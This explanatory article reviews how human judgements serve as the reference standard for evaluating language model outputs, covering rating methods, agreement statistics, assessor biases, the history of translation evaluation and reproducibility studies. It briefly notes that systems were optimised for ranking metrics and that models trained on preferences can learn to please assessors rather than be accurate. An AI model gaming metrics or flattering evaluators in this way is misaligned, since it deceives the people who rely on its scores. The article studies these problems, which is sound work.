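# Human Judgement as the Costly Reference Standard in Language Model Evaluation

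## What does it mean to use human judgement as ground truth?

Language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write text in response to requests. Their developers need to know how good that text is and whether one model writes better than another. For many tasks, the accepted method is to show people the outputs and record their judgements. Researchers then use those judgements as the reference standard, which means they treat them as correct when checking a cheaper measurement against them.

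Papers use two older names for such a standard. "Ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where someone stands in a field and notes what grows there so that an analyst can check a satellite image. "Gold standard" comes from medicine, where it means the best test available under reasonable conditions, which may still misdiagnose some patients. The medical sense fits human judgement of text better, because a panel, meaning the people whose judgements a researcher combines, often gives the best measurement available, but no direct observation can confirm that it is right. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the methods, calls this the imperfect gold standard problem and notes that researchers often treat fallible human labels as authoritative.

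### A task without an answer key

A program can check a model's multiplication by comparing the output with the right answer. But suppose someone asks two models for a three-sentence summary of a news article. One recounts the events in order but leaves out why they matter. The other explains the consequences but omits a casualty figure. Neither summary contains a mistake, and which is better depends on what the reader needed.

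Rewarding the model that comes closest to a human-written summary is difficult because people write different summaries. *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) presents a dataset of Norwegian news articles, each summarised by several people. Some summaries give only the essential facts, while others tell a story, and they vary in whether they stress the key events, the implications or the causes. *References Matter* (2025) measured how such differences affect scores. It took 100 news articles with eleven human-written summaries each and scored every summary by its word overlap with the other ten. On one version of the measure, which runs from 0 to 100, the human summaries averaged about 28. On another, scores for different people's summaries of the same article spread over about 35 points on average. The study also ranked a set of models by word overlap with one human summary drawn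 for each article, and repeated the draw many times. The rankings resembled each other only very weakly to moderately, and some pairs tended to order the models in opposite ways.

Human-written text is not necessarily better than a model's. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found that summaries by well-paid freelance writers might not significantly outperform those of the models available at the time, and warned that treating such summaries as ground truth may be too restrictive.

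People can judge outputs directly, without an answer key, but someone still has to decide what "better" means. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) showed assessors six summaries of each document, one by a person and five by then-current models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three assessors rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked the six overall. The human summaries won between 66% and 90% of their comparisons with the models. They led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but trailed GPT and Claude on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. Judging by coherence alone would therefore give a different winner than judging by content.

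A year earlier, in *References Matter*, three master's students mostly gave older models higher marks than human writers. They also rated separate qualities, so the rating format alone can't explain why the two studies' results differ. The studies also used different documents, writers, models and assessors.

### How people give their judgements

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers on the generation of longer texts and counts the methods used to collect judgements. Yes-or-no questions were the most common, used in 26% of papers. Pairwise comparisons and Likert scales (graded answers, typically from 1 to 5) were each used in 22%, other numeric scales in 21%, sorting into categories in 13% and ranking in 3%. Some papers used more than one method.

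A yes-or-no question, such as whether a summary is faithful to its article, works well when the boundary between yes and no is clear. But a summary with one wrong date gets the same "no" as a summary full of made-up claims. A rating scale records these differences in degree, but one person's 3 may be another's 4. Averaging the ratings also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though they may not be equal.

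In pairwise preference, assessors see two outputs and pick one, so they don't need a private rating scale. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes a 2010 experiment by Belz and Kow in which preferences were more sensitive than ratings to differences between systems and varied less from person to person. However, preferences don't measure absolute quality, since the better of two bad answers still wins. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this. On its website, researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote on answers from two randomly chosen models. They can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, and 587 of 20,832 votes were "both bad". Ranking extends the comparison to several outputs at once; a ranking of six summaries implies fifteen pairwise results.

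Assessors can also mark specific errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to say whether each output contained any of ten error types, among them repetition, refusal to answer and factual error. A different group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that refusals lowered the overall score most and factual errors far less, so an output with a false statement could still get a respectable score. Rubrics are meant to prevent this by giving assessors a written list of criteria, often with a description of what earns each mark ("3: covers the main event but omits its cause"). They make vague impressions narrower and easier to agree on, though whoever writes the rubric has decided in advance what counts as quality.

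Assessors, the people who do the judging, include crowdworkers, domain experts and users. Crowdworkers take small paid tasks through online platforms. Domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers, can spot errors that others miss. Users judge answers to their own questions and have an advantage over experts because they know what they wanted to find out. Mei and colleagues found that, among papers that gave some background on their assessors, half had recruited domain experts, 31% students, and 13% the papers' own authors. The most common panel size was three people.

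### From single judgements to a score

Suppose models A and B each summarise the same four articles, and three assessors, Ruth, Omar and Jan, rate all eight summaries from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Ruth | Omar | Jan | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, article 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| A, article 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| A, article 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| A, article 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| B, article 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
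| B, article 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| B, article 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |
| B, article 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |

Model A has an average score of 3.75 and model B has 3.25. This is a system-level comparison because it compares the models' average scores. An instance-level comparison looks at single outputs, such as the summaries of article 3, where B's was much better than A's.

Combining the same ratings in other ways gives different numbers. A has the higher mean on three of the four articles, so its win rate is 75%. Three of A's summaries pass if a majority of raters must give a 4 or 5, but only two pass if the mean rating must be at least 4.

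When there are dozens of models and some pairs are compared more often than others, researchers usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each language model a strength and sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their strengths. Researchers then choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A gap of about 1.1 between two strengths corresponds to a 75% win rate. Zhao and colleagues ranked 47 models this way.

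How far do the assessors agree? Ruth and Omar gave the same score to only two summaries of eight, yet they were never more than a point apart. On pass or fail they differ once, over B's summary of article 1, so their raw agreement is 7/8, or 87.5%. Some of that would have happened anyway. Ruth passed five summaries and Omar four. Had they handed out passes at those rates without reading a word, both would have passed a given summary with probability 5/8 × 4/8 and failed it with probability 3/8 × 4/8, which makes 0.5 in all. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

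κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

Ruth and Omar thus reached three quarters of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For larger panels, researchers often average the raw agreement over all pairs (83% here) and report Krippendorff's alpha. This related measure works for any number of assessors and can count ratings that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

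Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, which urged computational linguists to adopt kappa, Carletta (1996) calculated that two people who each use one of two labels 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items by chance alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive and raw agreement exceeded 85%, but alpha stayed below 0.45. When one label is this rare and there are only 100 texts, changing a single label can change alpha a lot, so a low alpha doesn't prove that the annotators were careless. Carletta cites a rule of thumb from content analysis that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions, but warns that the acceptable level depends on what the labels are for.

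Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ruth's and Omar's ratings have a correlation of 0.67. It would stay the same if Omar lowered all his ratings by one point.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Kappa and alpha measure reliability, the consistency of judgements across assessors or repetitions. Validity is whether the score measures the quality that researchers say it measures. Poor reliability casts doubt on validity, because when assessors contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the question doesn't suit the material. But consistent judgements can still be invalid. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

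Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed fairly well on whether an output contained a factual error, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or hesitantly, and carefully checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text sounded authoritative. They also reported more errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers concede that their own labels are not a neutral standard either, and they measured the 0.64 agreement on an earlier batch of outputs. Still, the most likely explanation is that the crowdworkers' factuality scores partly reflected tone.

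An error of that kind behaves differently from random error, which comes from things like a lapse of attention or an unusual article and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of articles. In the worked example, A leads B by an average of 0.5 points, but the lead on the four articles is 1, 1, −2 and 2. With so wide a spread, the standard error of the average (the typical size of its chance fluctuation) is about 0.87, so the lead could easily be luck. With 400 articles and the same spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.09.

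Now suppose that all three assessors give half a point extra to longer summaries, and that A's summary is always the longer one. A's whole lead is then bias, meaning error that does not shrink as more items are scored. After 400 articles the lead would still be 0.5 but would look far more certain.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers by models with web search. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations irrelevant to the claim they were attached to were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and the researchers do not treat the preferred answer as objectively correct. Still, the votes were not random. Three experts who judged 100 of the conversations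 agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%, so kappa is 0.36.

People do not always prefer answers with more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions, in SciArena and a second dataset, preferred fewer citations from more diverse sources. In the second dataset they also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can notice such a mismatch without leaving the page, but they have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant, which may partly explain why the results differ. Whatever the reason, a bias found in one panel on one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

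Whether a preference for longer or more confident answers counts as an error depends on what the votes are used to show. They may be a valid measure of user satisfaction but a poor measure of accuracy.

### Three uses of the same judgements

The most direct way to evaluate models with human judgement is to have people judge their outputs and combine the judgements into scores, as in SciArena's ranking. Any bias in the panel's judgements directly affects the scores.

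Researchers also use human judgements to validate cheaper substitutes, such as word-overlap metrics or LLM judges (language models that score or compare outputs). They call this testing of evaluation methods meta-evaluation. Zhao and colleagues reused their voters' preferences for it and found that the best judge they tried in 2025, OpenAI's o3, matched the researcher's preference 65.1% of the time. A substitute can rank models correctly and still fail to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. If it gave 4 to every summary by model A and 3 to every summary by model B, it would rank the two models correctly but be useless for choosing between the summaries of article 3. A substitute can also score well by sharing the panel's biases. Many studies skip the check. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46% of papers on text generation in 2025 used LLM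 judges and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% tested a judge against people.

Finally, researchers can use a small number of human judgements as calibration labels, to estimate a substitute's error and subtract it. Suppose an LLM judge gives 2,000 summaries an average score of 4.2. A human panel rates a random sample of 100, and the judge's scores on that sample average 0.4 higher than the panel's. The corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 3.8. This is an estimate of the average score the panel would have given all 2,000 summaries, so if the panel overrates confident prose, the corrected average contains the same bias.

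## Why are people the reference standard?

Subtracting a substitute's error from its score makes sense only if the human panel deserves more trust than the substitute. Papers that defend this trust often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that people define quality, that they detect it well, and that they are the best available means of measuring it.

Patients define whether a leaflet on how to take a medicine is clear, because a leaflet that confuses them isn't clear, whatever its author thinks. But they are poor at detecting a wrong dose, which a pharmacist would spot. Even for clarity, a panel of patients may be the best available measure only until someone tests whether readers measure out the right amount.

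### Quality as service to the reader

If quality means how well a text serves its readers, their judgement is what researchers want to measure, not a proxy for some deeper property. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by a committee advising US government agencies on machine translation, similarly states that a translation's quality "must be adequate to the needs of the requester". The committee thought it wasteful to polish a translation for a handful of readers, and more wasteful to supply a poor one when someone needed archival quality. On this view, nobody can work out a text's quality from its words alone.

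The argument for using people as the reference standard is strong for qualities that readers experience, such as clarity and tone, but weaker for accuracy. A leaflet that gives the wrong dose serves patients badly even if they like it. So even if a text should be judged by how well it meets readers' needs, their ratings may not measure this accurately.

Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, gave another reason why evaluation "must rest ultimately upon subjective judgments". If an objective measure of translations existed, such as some form of word count, developers could build it into their translation programs. The programs would then be optimized for the measure, so a good score would no longer be independent evidence of quality.

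This has since happened. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers had optimised some systems for the metrics used in the ranking. Some developers had used one of the ranking's LLM-judge methods as a training reward. But Carroll's argument now applies to human assessors too, because developers also train models on human preferences, and a model can learn to please assessors as well as to score highly on metrics.

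### Many good answers

People word good texts differently, so a program that compares an output with a stored answer will mark down good work. In *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) tried scoring a translation by the share of a model translation's words that it contained. In their example, the model translation is "The house is on the right", and a student who writes "The house leans to the right" scores 0.67 for matching four of the six words. When five people with a good knowledge of German and English translated a sentence, they scored between 0.73 and 0.86. They lost marks for choosing different words, and the lowest of them scored only 0.06 more than the student who got the meaning wrong.

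Storing more answers helps a little. When Miller and Beebe-Center pooled the words of six model translations, the top score for a set of student translations rose from about 0.86 to 0.95. But no list of answers will be complete. Koehn (2011) shows ten different translations of one Chinese sentence and notes that the same translators would produce more variants the next day.

This is a good argument against answer keys but a weaker one for using people as the standard. Pooling the six translations did not significantly change the order of the students, so an unfair score can still give a usable ranking. Many substitutes for human judgement also don't need a stored answer. Three of the five automatic scores that Kocmi and colleagues combined for most languages used no human translation.

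### How translation researchers settled on ratings

Miller and Beebe-Center had expected to test other methods against human ratings. They asked ten or eleven people who spoke the source language to compare each translation with the original and rate it from 0 to 100. The judges complained bitterly about the task and disagreed so much that only very general trends emerged. A second group then rated the same English texts without seeing the originals, and their ratings correlated closely with the first group's. The researchers concluded that judges relied heavily on how grammatical the English was, even when they could see the original.

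Pfafflin (1965) got more consistent results with narrower tasks, asking readers to judge how clear a text was or answer comprehension questions about it. A year later, ALPAC complained that the US government still had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and Carroll, one of its members, designed a more careful experiment.

John Carroll took six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines, and picked 144 sentences at random. To make a scale, he sorted about 200 practice sentences into nine piles, from hopelessly unintelligible to perfectly clear, and wrote a description of each pile. After an hour's training, eighteen Harvard science students who knew no Russian rated the intelligibility of the sentences. Each saw every sentence out of context and in only one translation, and timed the reading and rating with a stopwatch.

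The students judged fidelity indirectly. They first understood what they could from the translation, then read a careful English version of the original and rated how much it added to or corrected their understanding. The translation was considered worse if they learned more from the careful version. Eighteen people who read Russian did the same using the Russian original instead of the careful English version.

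*An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), Carroll's shorter account for ALPAC, gives the students' average intelligibility scores out of 9. The human translations scored 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Machine-translated sentences also took about twice as long to read and rate. Carroll used the times only as supporting evidence, since they don't directly show whether a translation is adequate. He called the validity of the ratings "more or less self-evident", but thought it desirable to check them against a comprehension test. Hutchins (1996) counts Carroll's study among the appendices that had as great an impact as the ALPAC report itself.

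Carroll's suggestion that rating intelligibility alone would be enough for practical purposes no longer holds. He based it on the finding that intelligibility and fidelity rose and fell together almost perfectly across whole translations, at a time when machines were bad at both. Today's models can write smoothly and still get the content wrong. In Liu and colleagues' study of summaries, GPT and Claude beat the human writers on coherence but trailed them on faithfulness.

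In the 1990s the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, also called DARPA) had to compare research systems that translated from different languages. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes ARPA's first attempt. For each language, three professional translators scored the output for errors of grammar, vocabulary, style and spelling. Twelve people who didn't know the source languages also answered multiple-choice questions about the translated articles.

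The evaluators then tried a cheaper method with nine people who needed to know only English. For adequacy, these assessors read a human translation cut into short fragments and judged how much of its content they could find in the machine's version. For fluency, they judged whether each sentence read like good English. The professionals had needed 26 minutes per passage, while the new assessors took 11 for adequacy and four for fluency on a five-point scale. Their scores also separated the systems more sharply.

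White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) report in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that it was very hard to get enough expert translators for a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree. ARPA abandoned the expert panels. In January 1994, thirty assessors made an average of 769 judgements each in one day. ARPA's choice of ordinary readers supports the claim that they were the best option available at the time and price, but not that they could judge translations better than translators.

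### Faults that nobody listed

A person can object to faults that a program or rubric misses because its author didn't think of them. ARPA's expert panels started with a standard government scale for grading human translators, but the evaluators had to change its limits because machines made so many errors, and such odd ones.

Automatic metrics still have gaps of this kind. According to Kocmi and colleagues, metrics that work without a human translation commonly give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. The organisers therefore named the target language in their LLM judges' instructions, whereas a person expecting a Czech translation would reject a Slovak one without being told to.

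But people can object only to what they notice. One sentence in Carroll's Russian book meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published translation was "each machine is far from being called an automaton", which means something else. Three students rated its intelligibility at 8.33 out of 9 on average. They discovered the problem when they read the careful translation, whose informativeness they rated at 5.67. The crowdworkers who overlooked factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' experiment had no such version to consult. People's flexibility therefore helps them catch faults that are visible in the text itself, but to catch other faults they need either expertise or something to compare the text with.

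### Checking every metric against people

The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which has compared translation systems every year since 2006, made the use of human ratings a rule. Its organisers, Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, wrote in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (2012) that they "define the manual evaluation to be primary" and use it to validate automatic metrics. The rule still applied in August 2025, when Kocmi and colleagues published an automatic ranking and announced that human results would replace it. They didn't use their main metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established how reliable these were in those languages. Mei and colleagues describe the same arrangement for LLM judges.

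Human judgement is hard to replace as the reference standard because new metrics are judged by how well they agree with it. If a metric detected mistranslations that human assessors missed, each detection would count as the metric's mistake. The practice of validating metrics against people therefore can't be evidence that people are right.

The word "define" is also open to the objection that averaging opinions creates a target by decision, whereas a measurement should discover something. The workshop's scoring illustrates this. Assessors ranked five translations at a time, and until 2011 a system got credit for every rival it beat or tied with. In 2012 the organisers began to ignore ties, because the old rule favoured systems that resembled many of their rivals. Such a change can reverse a ranking even when the assessors' judgements stay the same. If system A wins three comparisons, ties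 six and loses one, while system B wins eight and loses two, A leads by 90% to 80% under the old rule, but B leads by 80% to 75% under the new one.

Evaluators also have to decide whose judgement to use. One machine in Carroll's experiment garbled the sentence about automatons into words beginning "However it far/far not each machine". The three students who rated its intelligibility gave it 2.67 on average, while the three readers of Russian, who could guess at the original wording, gave it 6.00. An average of all six would describe neither group. ALPAC trusted the students' ratings more because the students resembled the people who would use translations. This was a sensible judgement about whose understanding mattered, but no rating could have settled that question.

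The objection is less damaging than it sounds when a question has no factual answer. Whether a letter of apology is warm enough depends on whom it is for, and someone has to decide. The objection is much more damaging when there is a fact to get right, such as the correct dose of a drug, because a vote can't change it. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction. It advises keeping disagreement as information when the question is subjective, but treating it as a warning when assessors differ over something like whether a patient can safely take a drug, and then calling in experts or checking outside sources.

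### What medicine does with an imperfect standard

Medical researchers face the same problem when a new test is more accurate than the established one. Statisticians can then treat the patient's true condition as unknown and estimate the error rates of all the tests together. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends borrowing such latent-variable methods ("latent" means unobserved), along with sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions about the standard's errors.

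A small example shows how anyone can estimate accuracy without an answer key. Three assessors label many texts as accurate or inaccurate. Ann and Ben agree on 74% of them, Ann and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. Assume that each of them is right more often than not, is equally likely to err on accurate and inaccurate texts, and errs independently of the others. If Ann is right with probability p and Ben with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

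agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so 2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.48 for Ann and Ben, 0.32 for Ann and Cleo, and 0.24 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying Ann's two values and dividing by the third leaves (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and Ann is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo.

The calculation's weak point is that it assumes the assessors' errors are independent. If confident prose misleads all three assessors, they will agree more often because they make the same mistakes, and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy. Adding assessors with the same weakness won't help.

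The method also assumes there is a fact the assessors can be right or wrong about, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a text gives the correct dose. Disagreements over style involve no comparable fact. A panel judging style can still be unrepresentative of its intended readers, as Harvard students might be of working engineers, but the remedy is to recruit different people.

### Outcomes instead of opinions

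Researchers can sometimes measure how well readers perform with a text instead of asking for their opinions of it. ALPAC cites a 1965 experiment in which people read Russian physics documents in English. With raw machine translations, they were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When a person had corrected the machine's output, these losses shrank to 3%, 11% and 13%. Such figures are more useful to a buyer of translations than an average rating of 5.5 out of 9.

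Outcomes and ratings don't always favour the same system. In ARPA's January 1994 evaluation, one French system and one Spanish system led their groups on comprehension, adequacy and fluency. Among the automatic systems translating from Japanese, however, LINGSTAT had the best comprehension result, with readers answering 51% of the questions correctly, but assessors gave it the lowest scores for both adequacy and fluency. This reversal may be due to chance, because the comprehension test distinguished the research systems much less sharply than the ratings did.

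Outcome measures have their own errors. For its 1992 comprehension test, ARPA had professionals translate English articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, and the systems then translated them back. When a reader gave a wrong answer, nobody could tell whether the system or the professional had distorted the article. Comprehension questions are also hard to write. Miller and Beebe-Center warned that very specific questions only test vocabulary, while very general ones are hard to mark.

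In software and mathematics, people are often not the best detectors of quality. Running a program's tests or putting a proof through a proof checker gives a firmer standard than human judgement. Defenders of human authority reply that people still decide what to test, since someone has to write the program's specification and state the theorem.

White and Taylor (1998), in *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, set out to rank the tasks US government analysts did with translations according to the translation quality each task required. Their provisional list ran from discarding irrelevant documents, which tolerates very rough text, to publication, which tolerates almost no errors. The same translation could be good enough for one analyst and useless to another, so it matters which task an evaluation counts, and measuring outcomes can't settle which one it should be.

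So the reply shows only that people define quality. White and Taylor didn't assume that analysts could also detect it. An analyst might say that a translation was good enough to work with when it wasn't, so the researchers also planned to have analysts use it for a task, such as finding the date of an event and the name of the perpetrator. Their performance would help to show whether the translation met the standard set by their needs.

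## How reliable are the human judgements?

Researchers who can't observe what readers do with a text usually ask people to rate it. Such ratings can serve as a reference standard only if a second panel, given the same outputs and instructions, would lead to the same conclusions. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, call this a basic requirement of every evaluation, particularly one used to test other methods. They add that hardly anyone in language technology checks whether human evaluations meet it.

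### What papers disclose

To judge a panel's reliability, a reader needs to know who its members were, what they read and how they answered. Mei and colleagues examined how often papers report this. They began with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. Keyword searches and a majority vote among three language models narrowed these to 3,620 papers on generating longer texts, of which 1,891 appeared to include human evaluation. The researchers drew 356 of those 1,891 from the 2024 and 2025 conferences, discarded 72 that the models had wrongly included, and coded the other 284 by hand.

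Researchers checked each paper for 20 items and gave credit for any mention, however little detail it gave. Not every item applies to every study, so they expected most papers to report 15 or 16. The median was 7. Five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that assessors judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
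| Number of assessors | 77% |
| Instructions to assessors | about 50% |
| Agreement between assessors | 46% |
| Assessors' pay | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |

No paper used a power analysis to calculate in advance how many judgements it needed to detect a difference of a given size. Among papers that stated the number of outputs, the median was 170 and the range was 10 to 23,040. Many real differences are hard to detect with 170 outputs. For example, if one model wins 57% of 170 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 64%, so the two models may be equally good.

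These figures measure what papers reported, not how accurate the panels were. A careful team may leave out its instructions to save space, and a careless one may describe everything. The median of 7 therefore means only that readers can check little. The coding also relied on human judgement and had some noise. After three weeks of training, the three assistant coders matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time (kappa 0.51). Most of those questions were factual, such as whether a paper mentions pay.

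Human evaluation has not kept pace with the research that needs it. Papers on generating longer texts rose from about 30% of the total in 2023 and 2024 to about 50% in 2025, while papers that also included human evaluation stayed near 20% of the total. Mei and colleagues' counts imply that the share of longer-text papers with human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. These percentages are approximate because language models sorted the papers, and a fifth of those in the hand-checked sample had been wrongly included. About half of the hand-coded papers used LLM judges. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used people to test such judges, although errors in those human labels also distort the assessment of the judge.

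### Trying to repeat the experiments

ReproHum, a multi-laboratory project, set out to repeat published human evaluations and learn what makes some more repeatable than others. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how the plan failed. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded those that were unsuitable, needed specialists such as doctors, or would cost more than $2,000 in payments to assessors. Of the remaining 116, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for others to repeat the experiment.

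The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers, and 39% replied. Many of those couldn't help, most often because they had left their graduate posts and nobody had kept the files. The team obtained enough detail to go further with only 20 papers. They chose six experiments and, while preparing to repeat them, discovered flaws, errors or bugs in five. Because repeating a flawed experiment faithfully would have told them little, they decided to correct and standardise each experiment, run it twice, and compare the two results.

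Attempts to repeat individual human evaluations have had mixed results. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three explanations of a fact-check, one a reference text and two written by models, by how well each covered the important points. Their results for 40 sets of explanations differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same main conclusions. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of how fluently a model continued a piece of text. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its pool of participants, and their own participants were more inclined to prefer one of the responses. The failure shows that the published result depended on something the paper hadn't specified, but not which panel was right. Two attempts are far too few to estimate how often human evaluations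 can be reproduced.

### How often do assessors disagree?

Disagreement between human judges depends heavily on how similar the outputs are. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 20 graduate-level students to compare answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, written by six models of very different ability in the easy condition and by one capable model in the hard condition. Two people judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders.

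The judges' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The researchers also counted how many judgements they would have to change to make the preferences on each question fit a consistent ranking. Each question had six answers and 30 judgements, and needed an average of 2.2 changes in the easy condition and 6.5 in the hard one. Some of this inconsistency reflects real differences of opinion, and some reflects lapses or the order of the answers. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also doesn't show that individuals contradict themselves, because no one judged the same pair twice.

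The hard condition is closer to what developers now face. When two versions of a model are almost equally good, their answers differ less while assessors' errors stay the same size, so a panel that could rank weak models may be too noisy to rank strong ones.

### The ceiling that noise puts on a substitute

Noise in the panel's ratings also limits how well any substitute can appear to perform. Suppose each output has a score T, the average it would get from an unlimited number of similar assessors. A single rating is T plus a random error. If the errors are independent and have the same variance as T, half the variance in ratings comes from differences between outputs and half from noise. A single assessor's reliability is then 0.5, and so is the expected correlation between two assessors' ratings.

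Averaging the ratings of three assessors leaves T alone and cuts the variance of the error to a third. If the variance of T is 1, the panel's average has a variance of 1 + 1/3, and its reliability is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of assessors k and single-assessor reliability r:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

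A perfect substitute would output T exactly. Its correlation with the panel is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The panel's noise is independent of T, so the covariance is just the variance of T, which is 1. The standard deviations are 1 for the substitute and √(4/3) for the panel. The correlation is therefore 1/√(4/3) = √0.75, or about 0.87, which is well short of 1 even though the substitute makes no errors.

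| Assessors per output | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

If an imperfect substitute's errors are unrelated to the panel's noise, its measured correlation equals its true correlation with T multiplied by the ceiling. With three assessors, a measured correlation of 0.70 therefore implies a true correlation of 0.70/0.87, or about 0.81. Without this correction, a researcher might attribute the panel's errors to the substitute. But the correction requires an estimate of reliability, and more than half of the papers that Mei and colleagues coded report no measure of agreement.

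In a small sample, a correlation can exceed the ceiling by chance. The ceiling in the table applies to scores for single outputs. When researchers compare whole models, they average over hundreds of outputs, which removes most of the noise and raises the ceiling towards 1.

More importantly, T includes every bias the assessors share, so it is not the truth. If they all favour long summaries, a substitute would look worse for ignoring length. A shared bias can also inflate the panel's estimated reliability.

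### Professionals and crowdworkers

When all the raters on a panel share a bias, comparing their judgements with each other won't reveal it, so researchers can find it only by bringing in different people or a different method. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) did both in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took translations that already had human scores from the 2020 Workshop on Machine Translation and had people judge them again in three ways. Crowdworkers rated each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6. Professional translators rated the same segments on the same scale. A second group of professionals marked errors instead.

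The error-marking method is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The translator reads the whole document, highlights up to five errors in each segment, and labels each error with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse adds 25. A lower total is better. Each text had ten translations, some by people and the rest by machines. The table shows how selected translations from Chinese into English ranked under each method.

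| Translation | Workshop's crowdworkers | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi (machine) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

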